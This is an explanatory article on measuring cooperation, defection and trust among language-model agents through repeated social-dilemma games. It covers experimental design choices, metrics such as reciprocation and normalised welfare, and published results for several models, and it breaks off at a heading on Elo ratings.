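# Coordination games as a way to measure cooperation, defection and trust among AI agents

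## What is a coordination game experiment with AI agents?

In a coordination game experiment with AI agents, researchers have two or more agents (AI systems that choose actions) play a game with fixed rules and points, and record what each one chooses. Today an agent is usually a large language model (a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that answers written prompts), which receives the rules in writing and replies with a move. The researchers want to know whether agents cooperate or exploit each other, and whether they keep promises and rely on partners who could let them down. Researchers have run experiments like this on people since 1950 and on computer programs since 1979, so most of the vocabulary predates language models.

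### Games, payoffs and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are the points each player receives for every combination of actions. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also includes what each player knows when choosing. In the simplest games, all players choose once, at the same time, without seeing the others' choices.

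The best-known game of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual story the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess. Staying silent is the cooperative move, because it costs the player something and helps the partner. Confessing is defection: it serves the player at the partner's expense. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests for language models, use these payoffs (your points come first in each cell):

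| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If your partner cooperates, you get 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If your partner defects, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives you a higher payoff in both cases, so you should defect. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this argument requires only your own payoffs and no theory about your partner's character or intelligence. But your partner can reason in the same way, and then you both get 1 when you could both have had 2.

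Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both players defect, one who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. The other outcomes are not equilibria. If both cooperate, one who switches to defection alone rises from 2 to 3, and if only one cooperates, that player gains by defecting too.

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Researchers write T for the temptation payoff (3 in the table), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P for the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. Many researchers also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by both cooperating.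 The payoffs in the table meet this condition, since 2R is 4 and T + S is 3.

### The stag hunt and the public goods game

Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation in that table from 2 to 4 turns the game into a stag hunt, with the payoffs given in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter now does best by matching the other, whether the other goes for the stag (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or a hare (1 rather than 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, one good and one poor, and no dominant action.

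The choice then depends on what you expect your partner to do. If your partner hunts the stag with probability p, the stag is worth 4p to you on average and the hare 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so the stag is the better bet when p is above one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better for every value of p, because cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 1 + 2p. Leibo and colleagues describe the difference as one of motive. Players in a stag hunt defect out of fear that their partner won't hunt the stag. In a Prisoner's Dilemma they have a similar fear, but also a motive of greed, since exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with one. An experimenter can't tell the motive from a logged "defect" alone, but the choice of game narrows it down.

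The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. In the three-player version in *CoopEval*, the payoffs work as if each player had one point and could either keep it or put it in a common pot, which grows by half and which the players then split equally. Each contributed point returns half a point to every player, so contributing raises the group's total by half a point but leaves the contributor half a point worse off. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 1.5 points. A lone free-rider ends with 2 while the two contributors get 1 each, and if nobody contributes, all three stay at 1.

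### What the name covers

In game theory, a coordination game is one in which the players want to match each other's choices. Drivers all want to keep to the same side of the road, and which side matters much less. The stag hunt is a coordination game, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is not, because a player wants to defect even when the other cooperates.

People who evaluate AI systems use "coordination game" more loosely. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Concordia contest, which had a scenario in which friends choose a pub for the evening. That is close to a coordination game in the strict sense. Other scenarios had merchants haggling over prices, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. In all of them, the players can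 do better by acting together than separately, but something may stop them. From here on, "coordination game" has this wide sense, which includes social dilemmas.

### Why researchers use games

The obvious alternative is to ask a model whether it is cooperative. That is cheap, but it yields only a statement. In a game an agent that cooperates gives up points it could have had, and a partner may take advantage of it. (Whether points mean anything to a language model is a fair question. They count only so far as its instructions or its training make them count.)

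The experimenter also knows every rule and available move in a game, and can run the same situation a thousand times while changing one feature. This is harder with people, who get tired and remember earlier rounds.

Game theorists can work out in advance what a player who cares only about its own points would do, which gives researchers a benchmark for the behaviour they observe. Tewolde and colleagues had six recent models play four social dilemmas once each, with nothing added to encourage cooperation, and the models defected throughout. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested player would also defect, because defecting scores more points whatever the other player does, so the result does not imply malice or malfunction.

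The benchmark is less helpful when an agent departs from it. One of the four games was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. If both name $5, each gets $5. But naming $4 is never worse than naming $5, and sometimes better. Once both players have ruled out $5, the same reasoning rules out $4, then $3, and both end up at $2. An agent that names $5 may be trying to cooperate, or it may not have followed the reasoning to the end. Experimenters use several games and many rounds partly because a single move can't show which explanation is right.

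### From human players to computer tournaments

Experiments of this kind are as old as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND, had two colleagues play a game with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times in a row. Flood and Dresher suspected that Nash equilibria were not the natural solutions of games, and their players did not settle into constant defection.

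John Nash, who devised the equilibrium, sent them comments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that play over a hundred rounds does not show what is rational in a game played once. He also distinguished games with a known number of rounds from games with a fixed chance of ending after each round. The distinction matters because if both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

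The argument starts from the last round, so it fails when no one knows which round that is. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the chance that another round follows is δ, the continuation probability. Your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects in every later round. You expect 2/(1 − δ) points in total if you always cooperate, and 3 + δ/(1 − δ) if you always defect. Cooperation does at least as well when δ is one half or more. So the same selfish agent may reasonably defect in a one-shot game and cooperate in a repeated one.

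In many human experiments with the public goods game, cooperation collapsed into free-riding after several rounds, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games*. Cooperation became stable when players could pay to punish free-riders from the previous round, but the net gain was low after subtracting the cost of punishment, and punishing was worthwhile only over many rounds.

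Computer programs entered the field in 1979, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts on the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs that would play it for them. Axelrod (1980) reported the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each of the fourteen programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs in each round were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won with an average score of 504. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

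Axelrod then ran a larger tournament, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The entrants had seen the first results, and this time they did not know how long the matches would last. Tit for tat won again, against 62 other programs. Axelrod attributed its success to four qualities: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and partners can easily understand it.

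People have probably drawn too much from this famous result. Tit for tat can never outscore its partner, because it defects only after the partner has. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-scored the first tournament by matches won, and tit for tat came last. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit for tat.) They also tried every way of splitting the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these 756,756 tournaments, and a program listed as T&C won 30%.

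The results of the second tournament have held up better. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving program code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so Axelrod's tournament might well have had a different winner with different random draws. They also found that the original set of entries was especially favourable to tit for tat. A player's score in such a tournament depends on its partners and the scoring rule, including when the players are language models.

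### Agents that learn, and agents that read

Axelrod's programs followed rules that people had written. The next generation learned by reinforcement, trying actions, receiving rewards and gradually shifting towards the actions that earned more reward. In life, cooperation and defection are ways of behaving over time, and they come in degrees. Leibo and colleagues used reinforcement learners to challenge the assumption in all the games above that "cooperate" and "defect" are single moves.

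In one of their two video-game worlds, Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. Firing the beam earns nothing by itself, so the researchers counted frequent firing as defection. The learning agents became aggressive when apples were scarce and peaceful when they were plentiful. In the other world, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are near it when one of them catches it.

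Leibo and colleagues then matched cooperative and aggressive players against each other and averaged the rewards to fill in a payoff table for each world. Both worlds contained Prisoner's Dilemmas, but when the learners had larger neural networks, defection went up in Gathering and down in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute this to how hard each behavior is to learn, which a payoff table does not record. They argue that a larger network makes hard skills easier to learn, and that the harder skill is defection in Gathering, where a player must aim a beam at a moving rival, but cooperation in Wolfpack, where players must hunt as a pair.

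Language models changed the method again because one model can play any game that can be described in words, whereas rule-based and reinforcement-learning agents have to be built or trained for a particular game. The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, made use of this. It drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the software around it, such as code for memory or calculations. The organisers put the agents into text scenarios that the teams had not seen, with unfamiliar partners, sometimes as the majority of the group and sometimes as the newcomer.

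The average agent scored 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline agent, which they call "rational". Smith and colleagues note that several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, so the teams may have tuned their agents too closely to the examples. The underlying model also sometimes failed to produce a meaningful move. The average score therefore partly reflects the abilities of one fairly small model from 2024, and is a poor guide to how well current models cooperate.

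## How is such an experiment built?

A language model keeps no memory from one request to the next, so a separate program has to run the game. In each round, it sends every agent a prompt with the rules, the record of earlier rounds and a request for a move. It then turns the replies into actions, calculates the points and adds the round to the record. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) extends FAIRGAME, a software framework that works this way. FAIRGAME keeps the experimenter's choices in a configuration file, separate from the wording of the prompts, so researchers can rerun the game with another model or in another language.

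The experimenter has to make these choices before the first match, and nearly all of them can affect how often the agents cooperate.

### Payoffs and labels

Small changes to the payoffs can turn one game into another. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard version, the temptation payoff is 5, the reward for mutual cooperation 3, the punishment 1 and the sucker's payoff 0. A "harsh" version raises the temptation to 7. Two players who take turns exploiting each other then average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get by both cooperating. So a 50% cooperation rate in that version could come from two players taking turns to get the highest average payoff, or from two who keep failing to cooperate.

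The prompt also has to make clear whether points are good or bad. In Huynh and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both choose A get 6 each, and two who both choose B get 2 each. If only one player chooses B, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Choosing A is cooperation if these numbers are rewards, but defection if they are penalties. Huynh and colleagues call the numbers payoffs, but they label A as defection and report the totals as penalties. They multiplied all the numbers by 0.1, 1 and 10 to test whether the size of the stakes matters. I would not rely on the results without knowing whether the models treated the numbers as rewards or penalties.

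Option labels matter less, but a model may pick one letter more often than another or tend to pick whichever option comes first. Affonso draws a neutral pair of letters, such as J and F, for each match and shuffles their order every round so that these biases average out.

### When the game ends

Players who know which round of a Prisoner's Dilemma is the last have no reason to cooperate in that round, and therefore none in any earlier round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

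The argument depends on each player expecting the other to follow it too. Suppose your partner plays tit for tat and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Over ten rounds you get 12 points if you always defect, 20 if you always cooperate, and 21 if you cooperate nine times and defect in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro's play was much like the last of these strategies in Affonso's ten-round games. It cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, whereas Affonso puts the usual figure for people at 10 to 20%.

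If the agents know which round is last, that round is very informative, because fear of retaliation can't explain cooperation in it. But knowing that the end is coming may influence how they play all the other rounds. Not telling them the number of rounds doesn't solve this, because they will guess, and the experimenter won't know what they guessed.

The usual solution is to end the game at random. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, which the agents know. The first round always takes place, the second with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. The expected number of rounds is therefore 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 5 for δ = 0.8 and 100 for δ = 0.99.

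The previous section worked out, for one set of payoffs, when cooperation pays against a partner that answers your first defection by defecting for ever (game theorists call this strategy grim trigger). The same comparison works for any payoffs. If you always cooperate, you get R in every round, or R/(1 − δ) in total on average. If you defect at once, you get T in this round and P in every later one. Cooperating is at least as good if

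R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms with δ on one side gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, so

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

Defecting later doesn't change the comparison, because the expected future payoffs are the same after every round. For payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is again (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. Affonso's standard payoffs also give 1/2, and the harsh ones give 2/3. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the threshold, since the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold.

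Cooperation can be rational above the threshold, but it isn't guaranteed. If your partner always defects, your best response is to defect as well, however high δ is.

Random endings are awkward in practice because match lengths vary widely. With δ = 0.8, one match in five ends after a single round, while a few run past fifteen. Tewolde and colleagues tell their agents that there is an 80% chance of another round, but play exactly 15 rounds. To score the game they described, they weight each round's payoff by the chance that the match would have reached it: 1 for the first round, 0.8 for the second, 0.64 for the third. They report a worst-case error of 4.2% of the payoff range from stopping at 15 rounds.

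Researchers should report both what the agents read and what the program did. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that each match has a 0.99 probability of continuing after each round, up to a maximum of 500, but also describes its matches as 500 rounds long. If chance decided the ending, fewer than 1% of matches would last that long.

### The goal in the prompt

Tewolde and colleagues instruct every agent to maximise its own total points. Under this instruction, the right choice in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, and the experiment tests whether the model finds it. With repetition and δ = 0.8 the task is harder, because the agent has to work out that cooperating may earn more and judge whether its partner will see this too. If the agent cooperates, that is evidence of strategic competence, but very weak evidence that it would give up points to benefit someone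 else.

Affonso used no system prompt (the standing instructions that usually come before a conversation), and the example prompt in the paper contains the rules, the history and a question, but no goal. The agent has to decide for itself what the points are for, so its choices reveal something closer to a disposition, a tendency the model has from training. But a text about two players and their points looks a lot like a game theory exercise, so the model may still adopt the goal that such exercises usually have.

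Recent models almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time in Affonso's games. The two studies used different models, partners, numbers of rounds and instructions, so these results don't contradict each other or show that Claude Opus 4.6 is nicer than the models in the other study. Measuring the effect of the instruction would require changing that one sentence and keeping everything else fixed, which neither study did.

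The missing comparison would also help explain why Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates in the last round. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but admits that it may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. If the same model defected in round ten when told to maximise its points, it would clearly be capable of that reasoning, and its cooperation without the instruction would look much more like a disposition. If it still cooperated, it might be missing the argument for defecting or disregarding the instruction.

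Other instructions fall between these two or steer the agents more strongly. Liu and colleagues ask agents to pursue long-term cumulative reward, to discourage short-sighted defection. Huynh and colleagues assign personalities, and their "selfish" agents contributed at most about 2% of the time in a public goods game, which mainly shows that the models follow instructions.

### Memory of past rounds

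The agent's only record of earlier rounds is what the experimenter puts in the prompt. If the prompt leaves out the history, the agent can't respond to its partner's earlier moves, and the repeated game is effectively a series of separate games.

A short history also limits how long a partner can punish a defection. Tewolde and colleagues show agents the last three rounds. If a defection leads to three rounds of mutual defection before cooperation resumes, then with their payoffs and δ = 0.8, the defector gains 1 point immediately but loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points, and ends up worse off. If the punishment lasted only one round, the expected loss would be 0.8 points and the defector would end up better off.

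Affonso and Huynh and colleagues show agents the complete history of play. This seems natural for a ten-round game but less obvious for long ones. Liu and colleagues varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds and found that its length can greatly change the cooperation rate.

### The partner

A scripted partner follows a rule the experimenter wrote, so every model faces the same rule and the experimenter knows exactly what the model is responding to. Affonso uses 13 scripts for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each tests something different. A partner that always defects shows how long a model keeps cooperating when it gets nothing back, and one that always cooperates shows whether the model takes advantage of it. A partner that chooses at random produces a history of both cooperation and defection, whatever the model does.

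Tit for tat and "always cooperate" make the same moves until the model playing against them defects. A model that never defects therefore gets no evidence that it could have exploited an "always cooperate" partner without retaliation.

The choice of scripts also affects an agent's average cooperation rate. Over ten rounds, an agent that plays tit for tat cooperates 100% of the time with a constant cooperator and 10% of the time with a constant defector. If the two partners are equally common, its average is 55%. With three cooperators for every defector, it is 77.5%, although the agent's strategy is the same. Claude Opus 4.6's 71.5% is an average of this kind. Affonso matched it only with scripts, as with the eight other models that the paper classes as frontier models.

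Liu and colleagues use self-play throughout, meaning that a model plays against a copy of itself. This takes few resources and shows what would happen if everyone used the same model. But self-play can't reveal whether a model that always cooperates with its copy might be easy for a different model to exploit.

In cross-play, different models play each other, so an agent's success depends on who else is playing. Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of their six models. In one public goods game, in which the players could also agree on payments to each other, Qwen3-30B ranked second when all six models were equally common. It ranked second to last when the researchers simulated a population in which successful models gradually became more common. Researchers therefore have to list the other players when they report a cross-play score. The number of matches also grows quickly with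 the number of players per game. If copies of the same model can play together, six models can form 21 different pairs and 56 groups of three.

### Whether the players may talk

Huynh and colleagues let their agents communicate only through their moves, which keeps the data simple. If agents can exchange messages before they move, the experimenter can also check whether they keep their promises. Non-binding messages, which game theorists call cheap talk, don't change the payoffs, so defection remains the dominant action in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, as Tewolde and colleagues point out. A message is more likely to help in a stag hunt, because a hunter who expects the other to go for the stag wants to do so too.

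Scripted partners are harder to build when the agents can talk to each other. The experimenter has to write the partner's messages in advance or have another language model generate them, and with generated messages the partner is no longer the same in every match.

### Repeats and records

Affonso set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1, as did Tewolde and colleagues. The same prompt can then produce a different move each time, so one match is weak evidence. Affonso ran five matches per combination of game and players for the 16 mostly cheaper models, but only one for the nine frontier models. Affonso's paper reports 51,906 matches overall, although its figures for the two parts add up to almost 58,000. Tewolde and colleagues ran three matches per combination. They warn that a single combination may not give a statistically significant result, so they rely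 on averages over many combinations.

Running more rounds per match is no substitute for running more matches. If two agents start defecting in round two and never cooperate again, the remaining rounds add many defections but hardly any new information. With only three matches, a model that is equally likely to cooperate or defect throughout a match would give three identical results a quarter of the time.

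For every round, the log should contain the full prompt, the model's raw reply, the action the program extracted from it, and the points. It should also identify the exact model version, the temperature, the partner and the match. Keeping the raw replies lets researchers check later whether the program extracted the right actions. Tewolde and colleagues ask each agent for a probability for every action and have the program draw the move, so their log also needs those probabilities, because an agent that gives cooperation a 60% chance may still end up defecting.

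### A complete example

The small experiment below tests whether telling a model to maximise its points changes how often it cooperates, a question that the studies above leave open.

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Models | Two, A and B, at temperature 1 |
| Payoffs | 3, 2, 1 and 0, described in words, with new neutral letters for each match |
| End | 80% chance of another round, which the agents know; 100 match lengths drawn at random in advance, with the same list for every combination |
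| Goal | Either "maximise your total points" or no goal at all |
| Memory | All earlier rounds of the match |
| Partner | Always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, a copy, or the other model; the agents learn only that there is "another player" |
| Talk | None |
| Repeats | 100 matches for each combination of players and goal |
| Log | Prompt, raw reply, action and points for every round, plus model version, partner, goal and match number |

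One hundred matches for each version of the prompt are enough to detect a fairly large effect. If the instruction changes the cooperation rate by 20 percentage points, 97 matches per version give at least an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, even if every match consists entirely of cooperation or entirely of defection. Detecting a 10-point change could require about 390 matches per version.

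The two models and three scripts allow six comparisons between the prompts. If the instruction had no effect, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one of the six looked significant, so the experimenter should pick the main comparison beforehand. I would choose model A against the constant cooperator, where defecting earns 3 points a round instead of 2 and the partner never retaliates. The matches against tit for tat can be used to check competence, since constant cooperation earns 10 points on average there and constant defection only 7.

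Matches against scripted partners number 2 models × 3 scripts × 2 prompts × 100 repeats, or 1,200. Matches between models (A–A, B–B and A–B), with both players receiving the same prompt, add 3 × 2 × 100, or 600. The total is 1,800 matches, with about 9,000 rounds and 12,000 requests to the models.

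## Which numbers describe cooperation and defection?

A ten-round match between two agents produces a log of twenty moves and twenty payoffs. Researchers reduce such logs to a few numbers so that they can compare agents. Every reduction discards information, so two agents that score the same on one measure can be playing quite different strategies.

### How often, and when

The cooperation rate is the share of an agent's moves that are cooperative. It doesn't show when the agent cooperated or what its partner was doing at the time. In Affonso's experiment, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in none of the tenth rounds. Its overall rate was 56.2%, about the same as an agent that tossed a coin every round.

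First-move cooperation is the share of matches in which an agent cooperates in round one. The partner hasn't acted yet, so a first-round defection can't be retaliation. This measure is noisier than the cooperation rate, because a hundred ten-round matches contain a thousand moves but only a hundred first moves. In a repeated game, it also can't distinguish goodwill from self-interest, since a selfish agent may cooperate first to get cooperation back.

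### Responses to the partner

Suppose two agents each play ten rounds against a scripted partner that follows a fixed sequence of cooperate (C) and defect (D) moves. One agent plays tit for tat, and the other alternates between C and D regardless of the partner's moves.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | D | C | D | C | D | D | C |
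| Tit for tat | C | C | C | D | D | C | D | C | D | D |
| Alternating player | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D |

Both agents cooperate in 5 of 10 rounds, including the first. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both earn 15 points, so none of the measures so far distinguishes between them.

Conditional cooperation separates them. It consists of two rates, which Affonso calls reciprocation and forgiveness:

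- reciprocation = P(cooperate in round t, given that the partner cooperated in round t − 1)
- forgiveness = P(cooperate in round t, given that the partner defected in round t − 1)

The retaliation rate is 1 minus forgiveness. The partner cooperated in rounds 1, 2, 5 and 7, so reciprocation depends on the agents' moves in rounds 2, 3, 6 and 8. Tit for tat cooperates in all four of these rounds and the alternating player in one. The partner defected in rounds 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9, so forgiveness depends on the agents' moves in rounds 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10. Tit for tat cooperates in none of these five rounds and the alternating player in three.

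| | Tit for tat | Alternating player |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Points | 15 | 15 |
| Reciprocation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Forgiveness | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The names somewhat overstate what the rates measure. The alternating player "forgives" 60% of defections even though it ignores its partner's moves, and an agent that always defects "retaliates" every time. A single rate therefore means little. The gap between the two rates is more useful. It is 100 percentage points for tit for tat and zero for any agent that always makes the same move. The alternating player's gap of −35 points is due to chance in this particular sequence, and would shrink towards zero over a long match against a partner that chose at random.

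The gap can be badly misleading when the partner reacts to the player's moves. Against tit for tat, the alternating player cooperates after 4 of the partner's 5 cooperative moves and after none of its 4 defections, so it looks like a tit-for-tat player itself. In fact, the partner is copying the alternating player one round late. Because the alternating player repeats its move every second round, it appears to copy the partner. Partners that play a random or fixed sequence avoid this problem. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, used random partners and plotted how often each model cooperated against how often its partner did, which gives a curve instead of two rates.

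Some strategies also depend on the agent's own last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after receiving one of the two higher payoffs and changes it after one of the two lower ones, so it cooperates only when both players made the same move in the previous round. Against a partner that flips a coin, its reciprocation and forgiveness are both 50%, the same as for an agent that also flips a coin. Splitting the rounds by both players' previous moves gives four rates instead of two, which distinguish these agents. Win-stay, lose-shift has a rate of 100% after mutual cooperation or mutual defection and 0% in the other two cases, while the coin-flipping agent has a rate of 50% in all four.

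Huynh and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise strategies. They generated artificial matches with four known strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift), in some cases with 5% noise in the moves, and then used the best classifier to label the language models' matches. They set aside matches classified with low confidence as possible signs of some other strategy. Even a perfect classifier could not always distinguish these strategies, because three of the four cooperate in every round if the partner always cooperates.

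### Payoffs and welfare

It is no coincidence that both agents in the example earn 15 points. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating always costs you 1 point and gives your partner 2, so

your average payoff = 1 − your cooperation rate + 2 × your partner's cooperation rate.

Here that is 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points a round. Once you know how often both players cooperated, their points add no information.

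Normalised welfare measures how well the players did together:

normalised welfare = (average payoff of all players − P) ÷ (R − P).

Welfare can be measured as the players' average payoff, rescaled to be 0 if everyone always defects and 1 if everyone always cooperates, so researchers can average it over games with different payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma that gives 3 points for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, welfare equals the average cooperation rate of the two players. With other payoffs, the two measures can differ. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents that take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points, so their cooperation rate is 50% but their welfare is 0.75. If the payoff for exploiting is 7 instead of 5, their cooperation rate is still 50% but their welfare is 1.25.

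An average doesn't show how the points were split between the players. In the 3, 2, 1, 0 game, welfare is 0.5 if both players cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the other half. It is also 0.5 if one player exploits the other in every round. Researchers can tell these cases apart by putting each player's own payoff on the same scale, where the exploiter scores 2 and the victim −1. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 also appear in practice, as when GPT-4o averaged −0.13 in Tewolde and colleagues' games without added incentives to cooperate.

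Some scores between 0 and 1 use a different scale. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) sets 0 at the lowest result each game allows and 1 at the highest. On this scale, mutual defection in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game scores 0.33 and mutual cooperation scores 0.67. The Concordia contest used the same type of scale, so its average of 0.426 doesn't mean that the agents achieved 43% of the possible gains from cooperation.

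### Contributions in groups

In a public goods game, the counterpart of the cooperation rate is the contribution rate, the share of the available points that an agent puts in the pot. Huynh and colleagues gave three agents the choice between contributing 10 points and keeping them. With k contributors and a multiplication factor r, each agent's payoff is

10 × r × k ÷ 3, minus 10 if the agent contributed.

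The values of r were 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, and a contribution means something very different at each end of this range. With r = 1.1, each contributor gets back 3.67 of its 10 points, so it loses 6.33 points and the two others gain 7.33 between them. With r = 2.9, it loses only 0.33 points and the others gain 19.33. An agent that contributes half the time when r = 1.1 is making large sacrifices for a small benefit, while the same rate when r = 2.9 may just reflect carelessness. Contribution rates are therefore comparable only if r and group size are the same.

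The simplest free-riding rate is 1 minus the contribution rate, but this counts an agent as a free-rider even when nobody else contributes. A stricter version uses only the rounds in which at least one other player contributed, and measures the share of them in which the agent kept its points. Neither rate shows why the agent did so. It may have been punishing free-riders, which it can do only by not contributing, although this also hurts any contributors in the group. To look for such reactions, researchers can calculate the contribution rate separately for rounds that follow zero, one or two contributions by the others.

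### Scores against many partners

To compare several models, researchers often have each one play all the others and average its payoffs. This average cross-play payoff is easy to understand, but it depends on the list of players. For example, in ten-round matches with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 per round, always defect earns 30 points against always cooperate, 12 against tit for tat and 10 against its own copy. Tit for tat earns 20 against always cooperate, 20 against its own copy and 9 against always defect. Always cooperate earns 20 against tit for tat, 20 against its own copy and 0 against always defect.

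| Average points per match | Each strategy entered once | Tit for tat entered twice |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| Always defect | 17.3 | 16.0 |
| Tit for tat | 16.3 | 17.3 |

Always-defect wins if each strategy enters once. If a second copy of tit-for-tat enters, tit-for-tat wins, although no strategy has changed. Testing two versions of one model can change the winner in the same way.

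In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a strategy can be scored against a natural reference opponent, one that plays its part of a Nash equilibrium. Even if there are several equilibria, they all give a player the same payoff. The games in this field are general-sum, meaning that the players' total payoff can rise or fall with their choices, and a player's payoff can differ between equilibria. The stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for example, has one equilibrium in which both players hunt the stag and another in which both hunt a hare. Whether hunting the stag is the better strategy depends on the opponent, and the rules of the game don't determine which opponent to use.

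Tewolde and colleagues conclude that in general-sum games an agent's performance can be measured only relative to a population. Mammadli and colleagues likewise warn against comparing scores between their own tables, because the opponents differ. (A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is a partial exception. Defecting earns more than cooperating in every population, but how many points it earns still depends on the others.)

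### Replicator dynamics

If the population matters, one option is to let it change. Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, increases the share of strategies that earn more than average and reduces the share of the rest. For AI agents, the idea is that users switch to models that do well. In a simple version, each strategy's new share is proportional to its old share times its payoff:

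new share = old share × own payoff ÷ average payoff in the population.

Suppose a population playing the one-shot game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 starts with half cooperators and half defectors. A cooperator earns 2 when it meets another cooperator, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1. A defector earns 3 or 1, so its average is 2. The population's average is 1.5, and the cooperators' new share is 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or one third. After another step it is one sixth, and then 1 in 21. Both types earn less as the cooperators' share shrinks, and the population's average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.33 and then 1.17, eventually approaching 1.

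Researchers choose how fast the shares change. Tewolde and colleagues multiply each share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and rescale. The first step would reduce the cooperators only to 47.5%, but the team runs 1,000 steps and then reports what each model would earn against the final population.

The final number mostly reflects how an agent does against the survivors, so an agent that is easy to exploit may look fine once its exploiters have died out. The starting shares can also determine the outcome. In the stag hunt above, the stag hunters take over if they begin as more than half the population and disappear if they begin as less. The simulation doesn't predict which models people will use, because users also choose models based on price, habit or coding ability.

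### Deviation ratings and Elo

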